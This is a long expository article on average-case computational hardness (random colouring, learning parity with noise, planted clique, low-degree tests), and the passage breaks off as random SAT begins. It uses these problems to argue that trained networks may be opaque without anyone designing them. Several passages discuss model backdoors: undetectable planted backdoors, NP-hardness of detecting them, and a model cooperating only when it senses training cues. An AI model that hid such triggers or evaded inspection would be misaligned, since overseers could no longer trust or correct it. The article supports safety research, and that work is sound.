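# Random hard problems and the opacity of trained neural networks: hardness without a designer

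## The argument, and what it means for a random problem to be hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems as their inputs grow. Its best-known results are about a problem's hardest inputs. Researchers also study whether any fast program can solve typical inputs, such as a graph or logical formula drawn at random. According to *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008), this work began in the 1970s, partly for the sake of cryptography and partly because people wanted ways to cope with problems that have no known fast algorithm. For several problems, it appears that no fast program can solve the random inputs, even though nobody designed them to be hard.

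A trained neural network is also a large object that nobody wrote by hand. It turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, which is determined by numbers called weights. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights. A program measures the network's error on example data, works out which small change to each weight would lower the error, makes those changes, and repeats. The resulting weights work, but nobody arranged them to be easy to read. One known obstacle to reading them is superposition, in which a network stores more features (recognisable properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap, so a single neuron helps represent many features.

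The random problems supply a precedent for an argument about such networks.

1. Some computational problems are hard on random instances that no adversary chose. (An instance is one concrete input: one graph, one formula, one set of weights.)
2. So hardness does not require a designer.
3. Checking what a trained network will do may be a problem of this kind.
4. So trained networks may be opaque although nobody obscured them.

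Step 2 follows from step 1, because a single example refutes the claim that every hard instance has an author. Step 3 follows from neither and needs its own evidence. Even if a random graph defeats every known algorithm, trained weights may still be easy to check. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, thought it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like a cryptographic disguise, but much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in some informal sense. They added that whoever inspects a network may have access to the whole training process and the training data, which could be enough to undo the obfuscation.

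### Hard for some inputs, hard for most

A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance. A few contrived instances are enough to make it hard. A problem is hard on average if no efficient algorithm succeeds on a typical instance drawn from a stated probability distribution. By convention, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size.

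Graph colouring shows how different the two can be. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and the problem is to decide whether each point can be painted red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. It is also NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for all its instances would yield one for every problem in NP. Hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist.

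A random graph on 4,000 points can be made by tossing a fair coin for every pair to decide whether a line joins them. If any four points are all joined to one another, the graph has no three-colouring. Four given points have six possible lines, so they form such a foursome with probability 1/64. If the points are split into 1,000 separate groups of four, the chance that none of the groups is a complete foursome is $(63/64)^{1000}$, about one in seven million. A program that looks for a foursome and reports that no colouring exists when it finds one is therefore fast and almost always succeeds. This makes three-colouring easy on average under this distribution, although it is still as hard as ever in the worst case.

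A different distribution can remove the shortcut. If each point has only about five neighbours on average, large random graphs almost never contain four points that are all connected to one another. Average-case hardness therefore depends on both the problem and the distribution, and Bogdanov and Trevisan call the pair a distributional problem.

"Typical" also needs a careful definition. Bogdanov and Trevisan show why average running time is a poor measure. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every input of $n$ bits except one, where it takes $2^n$. There are $2^n$ inputs, so the slow one adds a single step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, a change that theorists normally ignore, the slow input adds $2^{2n}/2^n = 2^n$ steps to the average, and the algorithm no longer counts as efficient. Leonid Levin's 1986 definition avoids this by limiting how often long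 runs happen. It requires that, for some constant $c>0$, the chance that the algorithm needs more than $T$ steps be at most a polynomial in $n$ divided by $T^c$.

The distribution of trained networks is hard to describe mathematically. Choosing random starting weights, shuffling the data and running gradient descent draws a sample from it, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the process. But nobody has a formula for the probability that training ends at a given set of weights. Impagliazzo (1995) complained in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that the distributions met in practice are often difficult to characterise. In complexity theory, a distribution is samplable if an efficient procedure can draw from it, even if no efficient procedure can compute its probabilities, and training fits that description.

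However, the category's main theorems guarantee hard-on-average problems, if there are any, only where the question or the distribution is artificial. Bogdanov and Trevisan concede that little follows from the theory when both are natural, and *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) makes the same point about random problems from statistics. Allowing any distribution does not help either, because under a certain peculiar distribution, an NP problem is easy on average only if it is easy in the worst case.

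### What "nobody hid anything" can mean

The phrase has at least three senses, and most of the evidence about random problems bears on two of them.

An object can lack a designer in three senses. It can be an unplanted instance, which is pure chance with nothing inserted, like the coin-tossed graph. It can also be a planted instance, in which someone inserts something chosen at random. For example, if someone secretly colours the points at random and then tosses coins only for pairs of different colours, the graph is certain to have a valid colouring, but nobody picked that colouring for being difficult to find. Two of the most studied random problems, learning parity with noise and planted clique, have this form. In the third sense, a process selected the object for another purpose. Gradient descent selects weights for low error on the training data, not for legibility or concealment. Selection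 might leave regularities that an inspector can use and a random draw would lack, but it might also tangle those regularities in ways that no random problem models.

Christiano and colleagues found this difference in a formal game about backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. In the game, an attacker first picks an ordinary function. The trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker picks a second function that differs from the original on the trigger but agrees with it on all but a small fraction of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins, provided that the fraction is small enough for the class of functions used. If the defender has only polynomial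 time, then under certain cryptographic assumptions no defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when the function and input contain enough information to tell the two cases apart.

The trigger must be random, since an attacker free to choose it could win too easily. But the game was prompted by the worry that a model might cooperate when it finds cues that it is in training and stop cooperating when they are missing. That trigger has to arise from the architecture and the data rather than from a random draw, which Christiano and colleagues say is a flaw in their analogy.

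The finished object may not even show which sense applies. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) considers backdoors that an attacker plants by adding doctored examples to the training set. It shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, no method can tell such a backdoor from a feature that occurs in the data naturally.

### Four tasks

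"Opaque" is also vague about what the inspector is trying to do. A survey by Wein (2025), *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, separates four tasks on random instances, and each has a counterpart for networks. (Wein's own names for search and certification are optimisation and refutation.)

| Task | For a graph and three colours | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Find a valid colouring | Is there an input that makes it behave badly? |
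| Certification | Prove that no valid colouring exists | Can we prove that there is no such input? |
| Detection | Tell a graph with a planted colouring from a purely random one | Does it differ from a normal network? |
| Recovery | Read out the planted colouring | What did it learn? |

Certification is the hardest to define. A certifier returns "no" or "maybe". It must never return a wrong "no" on any instance, and it must return "no" on a typical random instance. The search for complete foursomes is one such certifier.

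An efficient certifier can serve as an efficient detector if one guesses "purely random" when it returns "no" and "planted" when it returns "maybe". A method for exact recovery also gives a detector, because one can check whether its output is a real solution. If ordinary networks mostly have no bad inputs, and an attacker can insert one that no efficient test can detect, then no efficient method can certify ordinary networks, because that method would also detect the insertion. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such insertions for models built on random features, where the attacker tampers only with the random number generator. Detecting them would mean breaking lattice-based cryptography or refuting the conjecture that planted clique is hard.

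The tasks can also differ in difficulty. Wein gives the example of colourings planted in graphs where every point has $d$ neighbours, with a large fixed number $k$ of colours. Detection, and recovery that beats guessing, become easy once $d$ exceeds $k^2$, but certification becomes easy only once $d$ exceeds $4k^2$. Between these thresholds, a fast program can learn something about a hidden colouring, while no known fast program can prove that a random graph has no such colouring. Anyone claiming that networks resist inspection therefore has to specify which task they mean.

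Work on backdoors needs the same care. An undated and unsigned web note, *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, distinguishes three problems:

- Worst-case detection: given any network at all, decide whether some input produces a bad output.
- Inserted detection: an adversary has tampered with a known distribution of networks, and one has to tell the altered networks from the originals.
- Average-case detection: there is no adversary, and one has to decide whether a network from the ordinary distribution happens to have a bad input.

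The note gives a short proof that the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, even with one hidden layer. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each of $n$ inputs $x$ contributes $|x| - 2\max(|x|-1,\,0)$ to the output, which peaks at 1 when $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The output can reach $n$ only if every input takes one of those two values, which stand for true and false. Each clause of the formula, a condition on three variables, subtracts 1 when the inputs violate it. So the output reaches $n$ exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and a detector that worked on every network would solve every problem in NP. However, these networks are contrived, with weights set by hand to encode a formula, so the proof does not show that the problem is hard for typical trained networks.

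Inserted detection is also the wrong problem because, according to the note, whether an adversary added one backdoor hardly matters if the model was already full of bad inputs. The four-step argument requires the average-case problem to be hard. The note says that people conjecture it to be easy but gives no source or reason, so the remark is weak evidence.

### Five worlds

Nobody can yet prove that any problem in NP is hard on average. Impagliazzo organised the possibilities into five worlds, and nobody has ruled any of them out. He illustrated them with a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem Gauss cannot solve and then presenting the answer.

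In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or nearly so (P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time), so Gauss can find any answer that Grouse can check. In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but finding them is intractable. Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that occupies Gauss for more than a day. Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. Grouse can now stump Gauss by picking a secret $x$, announcing $f(x)$ for a one-way function $f$, and asking for an input that produces it. In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography works too, so Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree aloud, in front of the class, on a problem that both can answer and Gauss cannot. Impagliazzo judged that this world was, as far as anyone knew, the closest to the real one.

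Pessiland lies between Heuristica and Minicrypt, and Impagliazzo called it the worst of all the worlds. Hard instances are easy to generate there, but one-way functions do not exist, so nobody can produce a hard instance together with its solution. Any procedure that outputs a problem with a known solution starts from random bits. Without one-way functions, the procedure is easy to invert, so Gauss can work back from the problem to bits that would have produced it, rerun the procedure, and read off the solution. Grouse can therefore stump Gauss only with problems that Grouse can't solve either. Almost all classical cryptography needs one-way functions, as *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes, so almost none of it is possible in Pessiland.

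For the argument about networks, Pessiland is the clearest case of hardness without a designer. Nobody there can create a hard puzzle whose solution they already know, yet puzzles that nobody can solve are plentiful. Pessiland would, however, have a general method for inverting functions, and Impagliazzo points out that such a method would let one learn an unknown algorithm's behaviour from samples of its inputs and outputs. One could then predict a network on typical inputs, but the rare input on which it misbehaves might still be too hard to find.

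Average-case hardness in NP remains a conjecture because proving even one of these random problems hard would settle whether P differs from NP, the most famous open question in the field. If P equaled NP, every instance would be easy, including the random ones. Nor has anyone proved that random problems must be hard if P differs from NP. Typical instances might still be easy, a possibility called Heuristica.

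Nobody has ruled out even a more extreme version of Heuristica, in which every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes built on top of NP, is easy on average but some are still hard in the worst case. This version should be easier to rule out, since a proof against ordinary Heuristica would rule it out too. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, then all its problems have worst-case algorithms that run in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is only slightly better than exponential. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, showed that improving this to polynomial time is equivalent to a question about estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit, and that a large family of standard proof techniques cannot answer that question.

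Certain lattice problems are a partial exception. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe how Miklós Ajtai, in 1996, constructed random instances at least as hard as the worst case of a related lattice problem. But the lattice problems behind such results are not known to be NP-complete, so the guarantee depends on a separate conjecture that they are hard in the worst case. For most other random problems, the evidence is less direct. Researchers have long searched for fast algorithms without success, shown by reduction that one random problem is hard if another is, and proved that particular classes of algorithm fail.

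## Secrets chosen by chance: learning parity with noise and planted clique

Learning parity with noise and planted clique are planted problems, each with a secret chosen at random. In learning parity with noise, the secret is a string of bits used to generate a list of equations, and in planted clique it is a group of points in a graph.

### Learning parity with noise

In learning parity with noise, a solver must find a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits chosen by coin tosses. The solver receives a list of equations, each giving the parity of a random subset of the bits (0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are). For example, one equation might give the parity of bits 2, 5 and 9 as 1. Some of the stated parities are wrong, because each is flipped with probability $\eta < 1/2$, called the noise rate.

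In matrix notation, with arithmetic modulo 2 (so that $1+1=0$), the solver sees a random table $A$ of zeros and ones, with one row per equation, and the answers

$$b = As + e,$$

where each entry of $e$ is 1 with probability $\eta$. The problem also has a detection form, in which the solver must tell such a list from an unplanted one whose answers are pure coin tosses. As Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, note, the two forms are equivalent.

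Without noise, the problem is easy. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, adds one equation to another to cancel a variable, repeating until each remaining equation contains a single variable. A few more than $n$ random equations are enough, and the number of steps grows roughly as $n^3$.

Suppose the secret has 100 bits and the noise rate is 1/8. Elimination uses 100 equations, and the chance that all of them are correct is $(7/8)^{100}$, about 1.6 in a million. A single wrong equation typically changes about half the bits of the result. The solver can keep trying new sets of equations and test each candidate on the rest of the list. The true secret agrees with about seven-eighths of the equations, and a wrong one with about half. A computer can manage the 630,000 or so attempts this takes on average. For a secret of 1,000 bits, however, the chance that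 all the chosen equations are correct falls to about one in $10^{58}$.

Nor can elimination average the errors away, because adding equations also adds their noise. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, showed that the sum of $t$ equations is correct with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\eta)^t.$$

At a noise rate of 1/8, the sum of two equations is right 78% of the time and the sum of ten is right 53% of the time. With 100 unknowns, elimination adds about fifty equations to recover each bit, and their sum is right about 50.00003% of the time.

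Blum and his co-authors found a way to add far fewer equations, at the price of collecting far more. Their algorithm divides the $n$ positions into blocks and works through the blocks from the last to the second:

1. Group the equations by which bits of the current block they contain.
2. In each group, pick one equation, add it to all the others, and throw it away. The others no longer contain any bits of that block.
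3. Move to the next block and repeat.

At the end, the equations contain only bits from the first block. With enough equations, one will probably contain only the first bit of the secret. Its right-hand side gives a value for that bit that is slightly more likely to be correct than wrong. The solver repeats the process with fresh equations, takes the majority value, and recovers the other bits in the same way.

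For the 100-bit secret, four blocks of 25 positions require three passes, so each vote is a sum of $2^3 = 8$ original equations and is correct 55% of the time. Determining one bit of the secret takes about a thousand votes, and each vote uses up more than 100 million equations. At this size, the repeated guessing described above works at least as well. The block method gains an advantage as $n$ grows, because with the best block size, the time and the number of equations are both $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, whereas trying every secret takes $2^n$ steps.

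That is only a little better than exponential, and nobody has improved on it much. Vadim Lyubashevsky found a variant in 2005 that needs only slightly more than $n$ equations but takes time $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) calls both algorithms the state of the art and notes that researchers often assume their running times are optimal.

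### What a designer could change

An adversary who chose the secret, instead of leaving it to chance, would gain nothing. Given $A$ and $b = As+e$ for any $s$ whatever, the solver can toss coins for a string $r$ of $n$ bits and compute

$$b + Ar = A(s+r) + e.$$

Adding fair coin tosses to any fixed string gives fair coin tosses, so $s+r$ is uniformly random however the adversary chose $s$. The table and the noise are unchanged, so the solver has an ordinary random instance. If an algorithm finds $s+r$, the solver, who knows $r$, can add it again to recover $s$. An algorithm that works for a random secret can therefore be used to find any secret with the same chance of success. Any hardness must come from the random equations and the noise.

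The argument does not cover an adversary who picks the equations. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary equations and enough noise, but nobody has shown that random equations are as hard. The known method for linking the two cases, from Brakerski and others in 2019, adds up random selections of the given equations until the sums look uniformly random. Each addition increases the noise, so the method has to start from a noise rate of about $(\log n)^2/n$, only a factor of $\log n$ above the rate at which the problem becomes easy, and it ends with a rate close to 1/2.

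Aggarwal and colleagues reach lower noise rates by requiring only that the sums look random to an efficient algorithm. They show that an efficient solver for random equations would yield two algorithms, one that solves noisy equations built on a table $A$ and one that distinguishes noisy codewords of a related code from random strings. For every possible $A$, at least one of the two would work. Random equations are therefore hard if no efficient pair of algorithms can do this for every table. This worst-case hypothesis is new, and they acknowledge that nobody seems to have studied it independently.

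Choosing the equations deliberately can also make the problem easier. In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) constructed systems in which each equation contains few variables and the variables are spread about as evenly as in a random system. A polynomial-time algorithm can solve these systems even when a third of the answers are wrong, because their solutions form a known error-correcting code. Researchers had conjectured that spreading the variables this evenly guarantees hardness.

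### Planted clique

A clique is a set of points in a graph with a line between every two of them. The problem usually starts with $G(n,1/2)$, the coin-tossed graph from the discussion of colouring, where each pair of $n$ points has a line between them with probability 1/2. To plant a clique, one picks $k$ of the points at random and adds all the missing lines between them. The solver has to decide whether a graph contains a planted clique, or find it.

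Large cliques also arise by chance. The expected number of cliques with $k$ points in $G(n,1/2)$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2},$$

which counts the groups of $k$ points and multiplies by the chance that all the lines within a group are present. This number drops from large to tiny near $k = 2\log_2 n$. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, that expression gives about 40, but it is accurate only for enormous graphs. The formula itself gives an expected 131 cliques of 33 points and 0.0005 cliques of 34. The largest clique in a random graph on a million points therefore almost certainly has 33 points.

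A planted clique of 100 points would be far larger than any that chance produces, and an unlimited search would find it. But the graph contains about $10^{165}$ groups of 34 points, too many to check. The simplest fast method is greedy search, which starts at any point and keeps adding a point that has lines to every point chosen so far. Each addition roughly halves the remaining candidates, so the search on a million points stops after about 20, or $\log_2 n$, additions.

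Efficient algorithms begin to find planted cliques when $k$ is around $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 in this example. Counting each point's neighbours shows why. An ordinary point has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500, and membership of a planted clique adds about $k/2$. If $k$ is 10,000, members have 5,000 extra neighbours, or ten standard deviations, which is enough to identify them. If $k$ is 1,000, they have only 500 extra, and about 160,000 ordinary points exceed the average by that much by chance.

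In 1998, Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov improved on counting by using all the pairs together. They wrote the graph as a table with a 1 for each line and a 0 for each missing one, and computed the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to every point so that replacing each point's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers multiplies all the numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, about $n/2$, reflects only how many lines the graph has. In a purely random graph, the others are no larger than about $\sqrt n$. A planted clique adds one of about $k/2$. When that clearly exceeds $\sqrt n$, the second eigenvector's largest entries are mostly on the clique, and a clean-up step recovers the rest. Their proof covers $k \ge 10\sqrt n$, and the running time is of order $n^3$.

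They also showed how to find smaller cliques by guessing. Correctly guessing one member and keeping only its neighbours removes about half the graph but keeps the rest of the clique. Each further correct guess halves the graph again. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find a clique of $\lambda\sqrt n$ points for any fixed fraction $\lambda$, although the power of $n$ in its running time rises as $\lambda$ falls.

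Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, give the best exponents so far. On a million points, up to constant factors, these imply about $10^{12}$ steps for a clique of 607 points, $10^{17}$ for 215 points and $10^{25}$ for 76. So for a graph of fixed size, the difficulty increases gradually as the clique shrinks. The planted clique conjecture is that, as $n$ grows, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect or recover the clique if $k$ is at most $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

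### The same graph with nothing planted

In 1976, Richard Karp raised a version of the problem that has no secret: find a clique in $G(n,1/2)$ that is noticeably larger than the one greedy search finds. A graph on a million points has about 131 cliques of 33 points, but greedy search finds a clique of only about 20. Whether any polynomial-time algorithm can find cliques of $\rho\log_2 n$ points for some constant $\rho$ above 1 is a longstanding open problem, according to *How to Hide a Clique?* (Feige and Grinberg, 2020). The overlap gap property, a pattern in how near-optimal solutions overlap, may be part of the explanation. If the task is as hard as it looks, it is a clear case of hardness without a designer, since every line in the graph comes from its own coin toss.

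Certifying that a random graph has no large clique is closely tied to detecting a planted one. Suppose we want to prove that a random graph on a million points has no clique of 500. The statement is almost certainly true, as the largest clique has 33 points. But, as with colourings, an efficient certifier would also detect planted cliques of that size. If the planted clique conjecture holds, certification is therefore hard for cliques of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ points, even on graphs with no planted clique.

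This hardness would extend to most random graphs. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that if an efficient algorithm can certify even a small fraction $n^{-c}$ of random graphs for some constant $c$, then some efficient algorithm can certify all but an exponentially small fraction, though possibly with a different exponent in the clique size.

### When an adversary places the clique

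Feige and Grinberg studied a version of the problem in which the clique's location is not random. An adversary with unlimited computing power inspects the finished random graph and chooses which $k$ points will form the clique. The adversary can add lines between those points but cannot change anything else.

In $G(n,1/2)$, efficient algorithms can withstand this freedom in the range where they already worked. For every fixed $\varepsilon>0$ and every $k \ge \varepsilon\sqrt n$, Feige and Grinberg give a polynomial-time algorithm that almost surely finds the largest clique, whatever the adversary does. They had to modify an earlier algorithm, which relied on the planted clique being the largest. An adversary could make that algorithm fail by picking a small set of points and planting the clique among their common neighbours, so that a few of those points extended the planted clique. In much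 sparser graphs, cliques are easy to find for every $k$, with or without an adversary.

For independent sets, which are groups of points with no lines between them, the adversary can make the problem much harder. In $G(n,1/2)$, finding an independent set is the same problem as finding a clique, because one can swap lines and gaps. In sparse graphs the two problems differ. For example, one can draw a line between each pair of a million points with probability 1/1,000, then plant an independent set of 500,000 points by deleting the lines inside it. If the set is random, its members have about 500 neighbours each and the other points have about 1,000, so counting neighbours reveals the set. If an adversary places the set, then for graphs of this type no polynomial-time algorithm can find any independent set of that size against every strategy, unless all NP problems have efficient randomised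 algorithms. Feige and Grinberg prove this for line probabilities of $n^{\delta-1}$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and sets of between a constant times $n^{1-\delta}\log n$ and $2n/3$ points.

A designer can therefore create hardness in a mostly random object that would otherwise be easy.

Their algorithm for cliques does not reach the range where planted clique is thought to be hard, with $k$ far below $\sqrt n$. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that, in this range, if an efficient algorithm can find randomly planted cliques, then another can find large cliques in every incompressible graph that contains them. A graph is incompressible if no program much shorter than the description of a typical planted graph can print it. So if random planted graphs are easy, a designer who wants a hard one must give it some regularity that lets a shorter program print it.

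A designer could still make a clique harder to detect than random planting does. Random planting is faintly detectable because it adds lines. A clique of 100 in a graph of a million points adds about 2,475 lines, while the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 354,000. Guessing "planted" whenever the total is above average is therefore right about 50.1% of the time. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, proved that if the planted clique conjecture holds, no efficient test's advantage over chance can be more than about 1.25 times that of this test. They also found another way to plant cliques that, under the same conjecture, keeps every efficient test's advantage smaller than any chosen power of $1/n$.

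### The evidence of hardness

Cryptographers rely on both problems. Learning parity with noise is one of the few known foundations for public-key encryption, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds such encryption from planted clique combined with a problem about noisy equations. Its version of the conjecture also rules out algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time. Cryptographers believe both problems are hard partly because decades of attacks have failed and partly because proofs show that certain kinds of algorithm cannot succeed.

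For parity, the classic proof concerns statistical queries. An algorithm of this kind has no access to individual equations. It can only request the probability that a random, correctly answered equation has some property, and it receives the value with an error of up to a tolerance $\tau$. Two different secrets give the same answer for exactly half of all subsets of bits, so they are uncorrelated, and a typical average is nearly the same for almost every secret. Each query rules out very few of them. The theorem, which Blum and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that with $d$ almost uncorrelated candidates, either the number of queries or $1/\tau$ must be at least $\frac12 d^{1/3}$. A secret of 100 bits has $2^{100}$ candidates, so the bound is about five billion. (Gradient descent also works from averages over examples, which makes parity a standard hard target for it.)

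The bound does not rule out every efficient algorithm, however. It also holds when the noise rate is zero, and Gaussian elimination then solves the problem quickly. Even with noise, if the secret's 1s can lie only in the first $\log n \log\log n$ positions, up to a constant factor, the algorithm of Blum and colleagues runs in polynomial time, although no efficient statistical-query algorithm exists.

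For cliques, the best-known proof is about the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger convex optimisation problems. A clique of $k$ points corresponds to a solution of certain polynomial equations. At level $d$, the method tries to show that the equations have no solution by deriving a contradiction from the fact that squares are never negative, using polynomials of degree at most $d$. This takes time $n^{O(d)}$. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2016 that on random graphs the method fails for cliques of up to

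$$n^{1/2 - c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$$

points, where $c$ is a constant. The real maximum is only about $2\log_2 n$. This is direct evidence about certification on unplanted graphs. Kunisky and Mao call it slightly weaker than the other evidence from restricted algorithms, since the bound stops a little short of $\sqrt n$.

Low-degree polynomials are easier to analyse. Such a test computes a polynomial in the graph's zeros and ones. The number of lines is a polynomial of degree 1, for example, and the number of triangles has degree 3. The low-degree advantage for degree $D$ is

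$$\max_{f}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unplanted}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{unplanted}}[f]}},$$

where $f$ ranges over polynomials of degree at most $D$. In words, it is the largest difference that planting makes to the average of any such polynomial, measured against the polynomial's ordinary random variation. Polynomials whose degree is about $\log n$ already cover most methods based on eigenvectors. In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage remains bounded up to a degree slightly above $\log n$, no polynomial-time test of any kind can reliably tell the two cases apart. He required the problem to be symmetric, so that relabelling the points makes no difference, and he required the test to survive noise, meaning the random replacement of a small constant fraction of the entries.

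Low-degree polynomials fail to detect a planted clique when its size $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$. Nagda and Raghavendra proved that, under the planted clique conjecture, no efficient test has a greater advantage than the best low-degree polynomial.

Hirahara and Shimizu showed that if an efficient algorithm finds planted cliques with probability $n^{-c}$, for some constant $c$, then some efficient algorithm finds them with probability exponentially close to 1, again perhaps for a different exponent in $k$. The conjecture that efficient algorithms sometimes fail is therefore equivalent to the conjecture that they almost always fail. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a similar result for learning parity with noise, in which a solver that rarely succeeds on long secrets yields a reliable solver for shorter secrets with less noise. Hardness amplification means that if planted clique is hard at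 all, the typical instance is hard, but it does not show that either problem is hard.

Hirahara and Shimizu also mention a 2022 conjecture that put the best advantage of any efficient test for planted cliques as low as $1/n$. The conjecture was false, because counting the graph's edges already gives a larger advantage, and the results that depended on it did not hold as published.

### Where the evidence fails

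Gaussian elimination is the oldest counterexample. It solves noiseless parity in polynomial time, while statistical queries, sum-of-squares methods and low-degree polynomials all fail. Researchers used to set this case aside as a peculiarity of linear equations, and a fragile one, because elimination fails with even a little noise.

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, found an exception that does not use elimination. In one version of their problem, each data point $z_i$ in $d$-dimensional space is random in every direction except a hidden direction $u$, along which its coordinate $x_i$ is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. The task is to find $u$ and the signs. The best earlier algorithms needed on the order of $d^2$ points, and lower bounds for sum-of-squares and low-degree methods suggested that no efficient algorithm could do better.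 The algorithm of Zadik and colleagues needs only $d+1$ points.

Any $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions satisfy a linear relation $\sum_i \lambda_i z_i = 0$, and the solver can compute the numbers $\lambda_i$ from the data. Taking the coordinate along $u$ on both sides gives

$$\sum_i \lambda_i x_i = 0,$$

even though $u$ is unknown. The only unknowns left are whole numbers, and a method called lattice basis reduction, which finds short vectors in a regular grid, can recover them. With 100 dimensions, this takes 101 points instead of something like 10,000. But a small amount of noise in the $x_i$ ruins the method, just as it ruins elimination.

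Zadik and colleagues concluded that Hopkins's conjecture does not cover planted clique. The conjecture applies only to problems that tolerate noise, and randomly replacing even a small fraction of the lines would destroy the clique. The low-degree evidence therefore supports the hardness of a related problem, in which the planted group only has more lines than usual. They had no reason to think that lattice methods would find planted cliques, but they also saw no principled reason to infer from these lower bounds that no other method could.

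Requiring noise tolerance was not enough either. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a general version of the conjecture, which linked higher degrees to longer running times. Its planted graphs store the values of a hidden polynomial over a finite field, with the points then shuffled. Any small collection of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, so the low-degree advantage is zero up to a degree of nearly $n$. Under the conjecture, telling these graphs from random ones should take almost exponential time, but an algorithm can do it in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, even with a constant rate of noise. The algorithm guesses which about $\log n$ of the shuffled points carry the key to the encoding, then applies a standard decoder that recovers a polynomial from badly corrupted values.

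Hopkins's polynomial-time version remained open until *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted it as well. In Mao's planted graphs, each point has a hidden vector, and an algebraic rule applied to two points' vectors determines whether a line joins the two points. Small sets of lines again look perfectly random. The test selects a few points, multiplies their entries in the graph's table together in many combinations, and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the resulting columns are linearly dependent. They almost always are in a planted graph, even after noise at a small constant rate, and almost never are in a random one. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

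These exceptions all involve exact algebraic relations that span many entries, while small groups of entries reveal nothing. Elimination uses linear equations and lattice reduction uses whole-number relations, and both kinds of relation break when a few entries change. The newer counterexamples use error-correcting codes, whose redundancy lets the relation survive noise. Błasiok and colleagues' easy equations have the same source. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that can still be detected efficiently after noise is added, but finding natural assumptions that do so is an open problem.

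Even that might not cover everything. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies the task of finding a lower-dimensional subspace that contains an unusual share of the data. It gives a simple polynomial-time algorithm that tolerates noise and succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail. The algorithm relies on how thinly random data spread out rather than on algebra. The problem falls outside Hopkins's conjecture because the entries of its unplanted data are not independent, but it is a natural problem that nobody built as a counterexample.

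None of these methods solves planted clique below $\sqrt n$ or learning parity with noise for random equations. In both problems the surrounding data are independent coin tosses, which leaves little room for an unnoticed relation. Training, however, leaves relations among a network's weights that nobody can list. If low-degree tests failed to find something in a trained network, that would be much weaker evidence of hardness than their failure on these two problems.

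## Random constraint satisfaction: finding a solution and proving there is none

No one hides a solution in a random satisfiability problem, just as no one hides one in Karp's clique problem. An instance is a list of random conditions, and the task is either to find a solution that meets them all or to prove that none exists.

A $k$-SAT formula has $n$ variables, each true or false, and $m$ clauses. Each clause lists $k$ literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. For example, the clause "$x_2$ or not $x_5$ or $x_6$" forbids only the combination in which $x_2$ is false, $x_5$ is true and $x_6$ is false. In a random formula, the variables in each clause are chosen at random, and each is negated with probability $1/2$. How hard the formula is to satisfy depends mainly on the ratio $m/n$ of clauses to variables.

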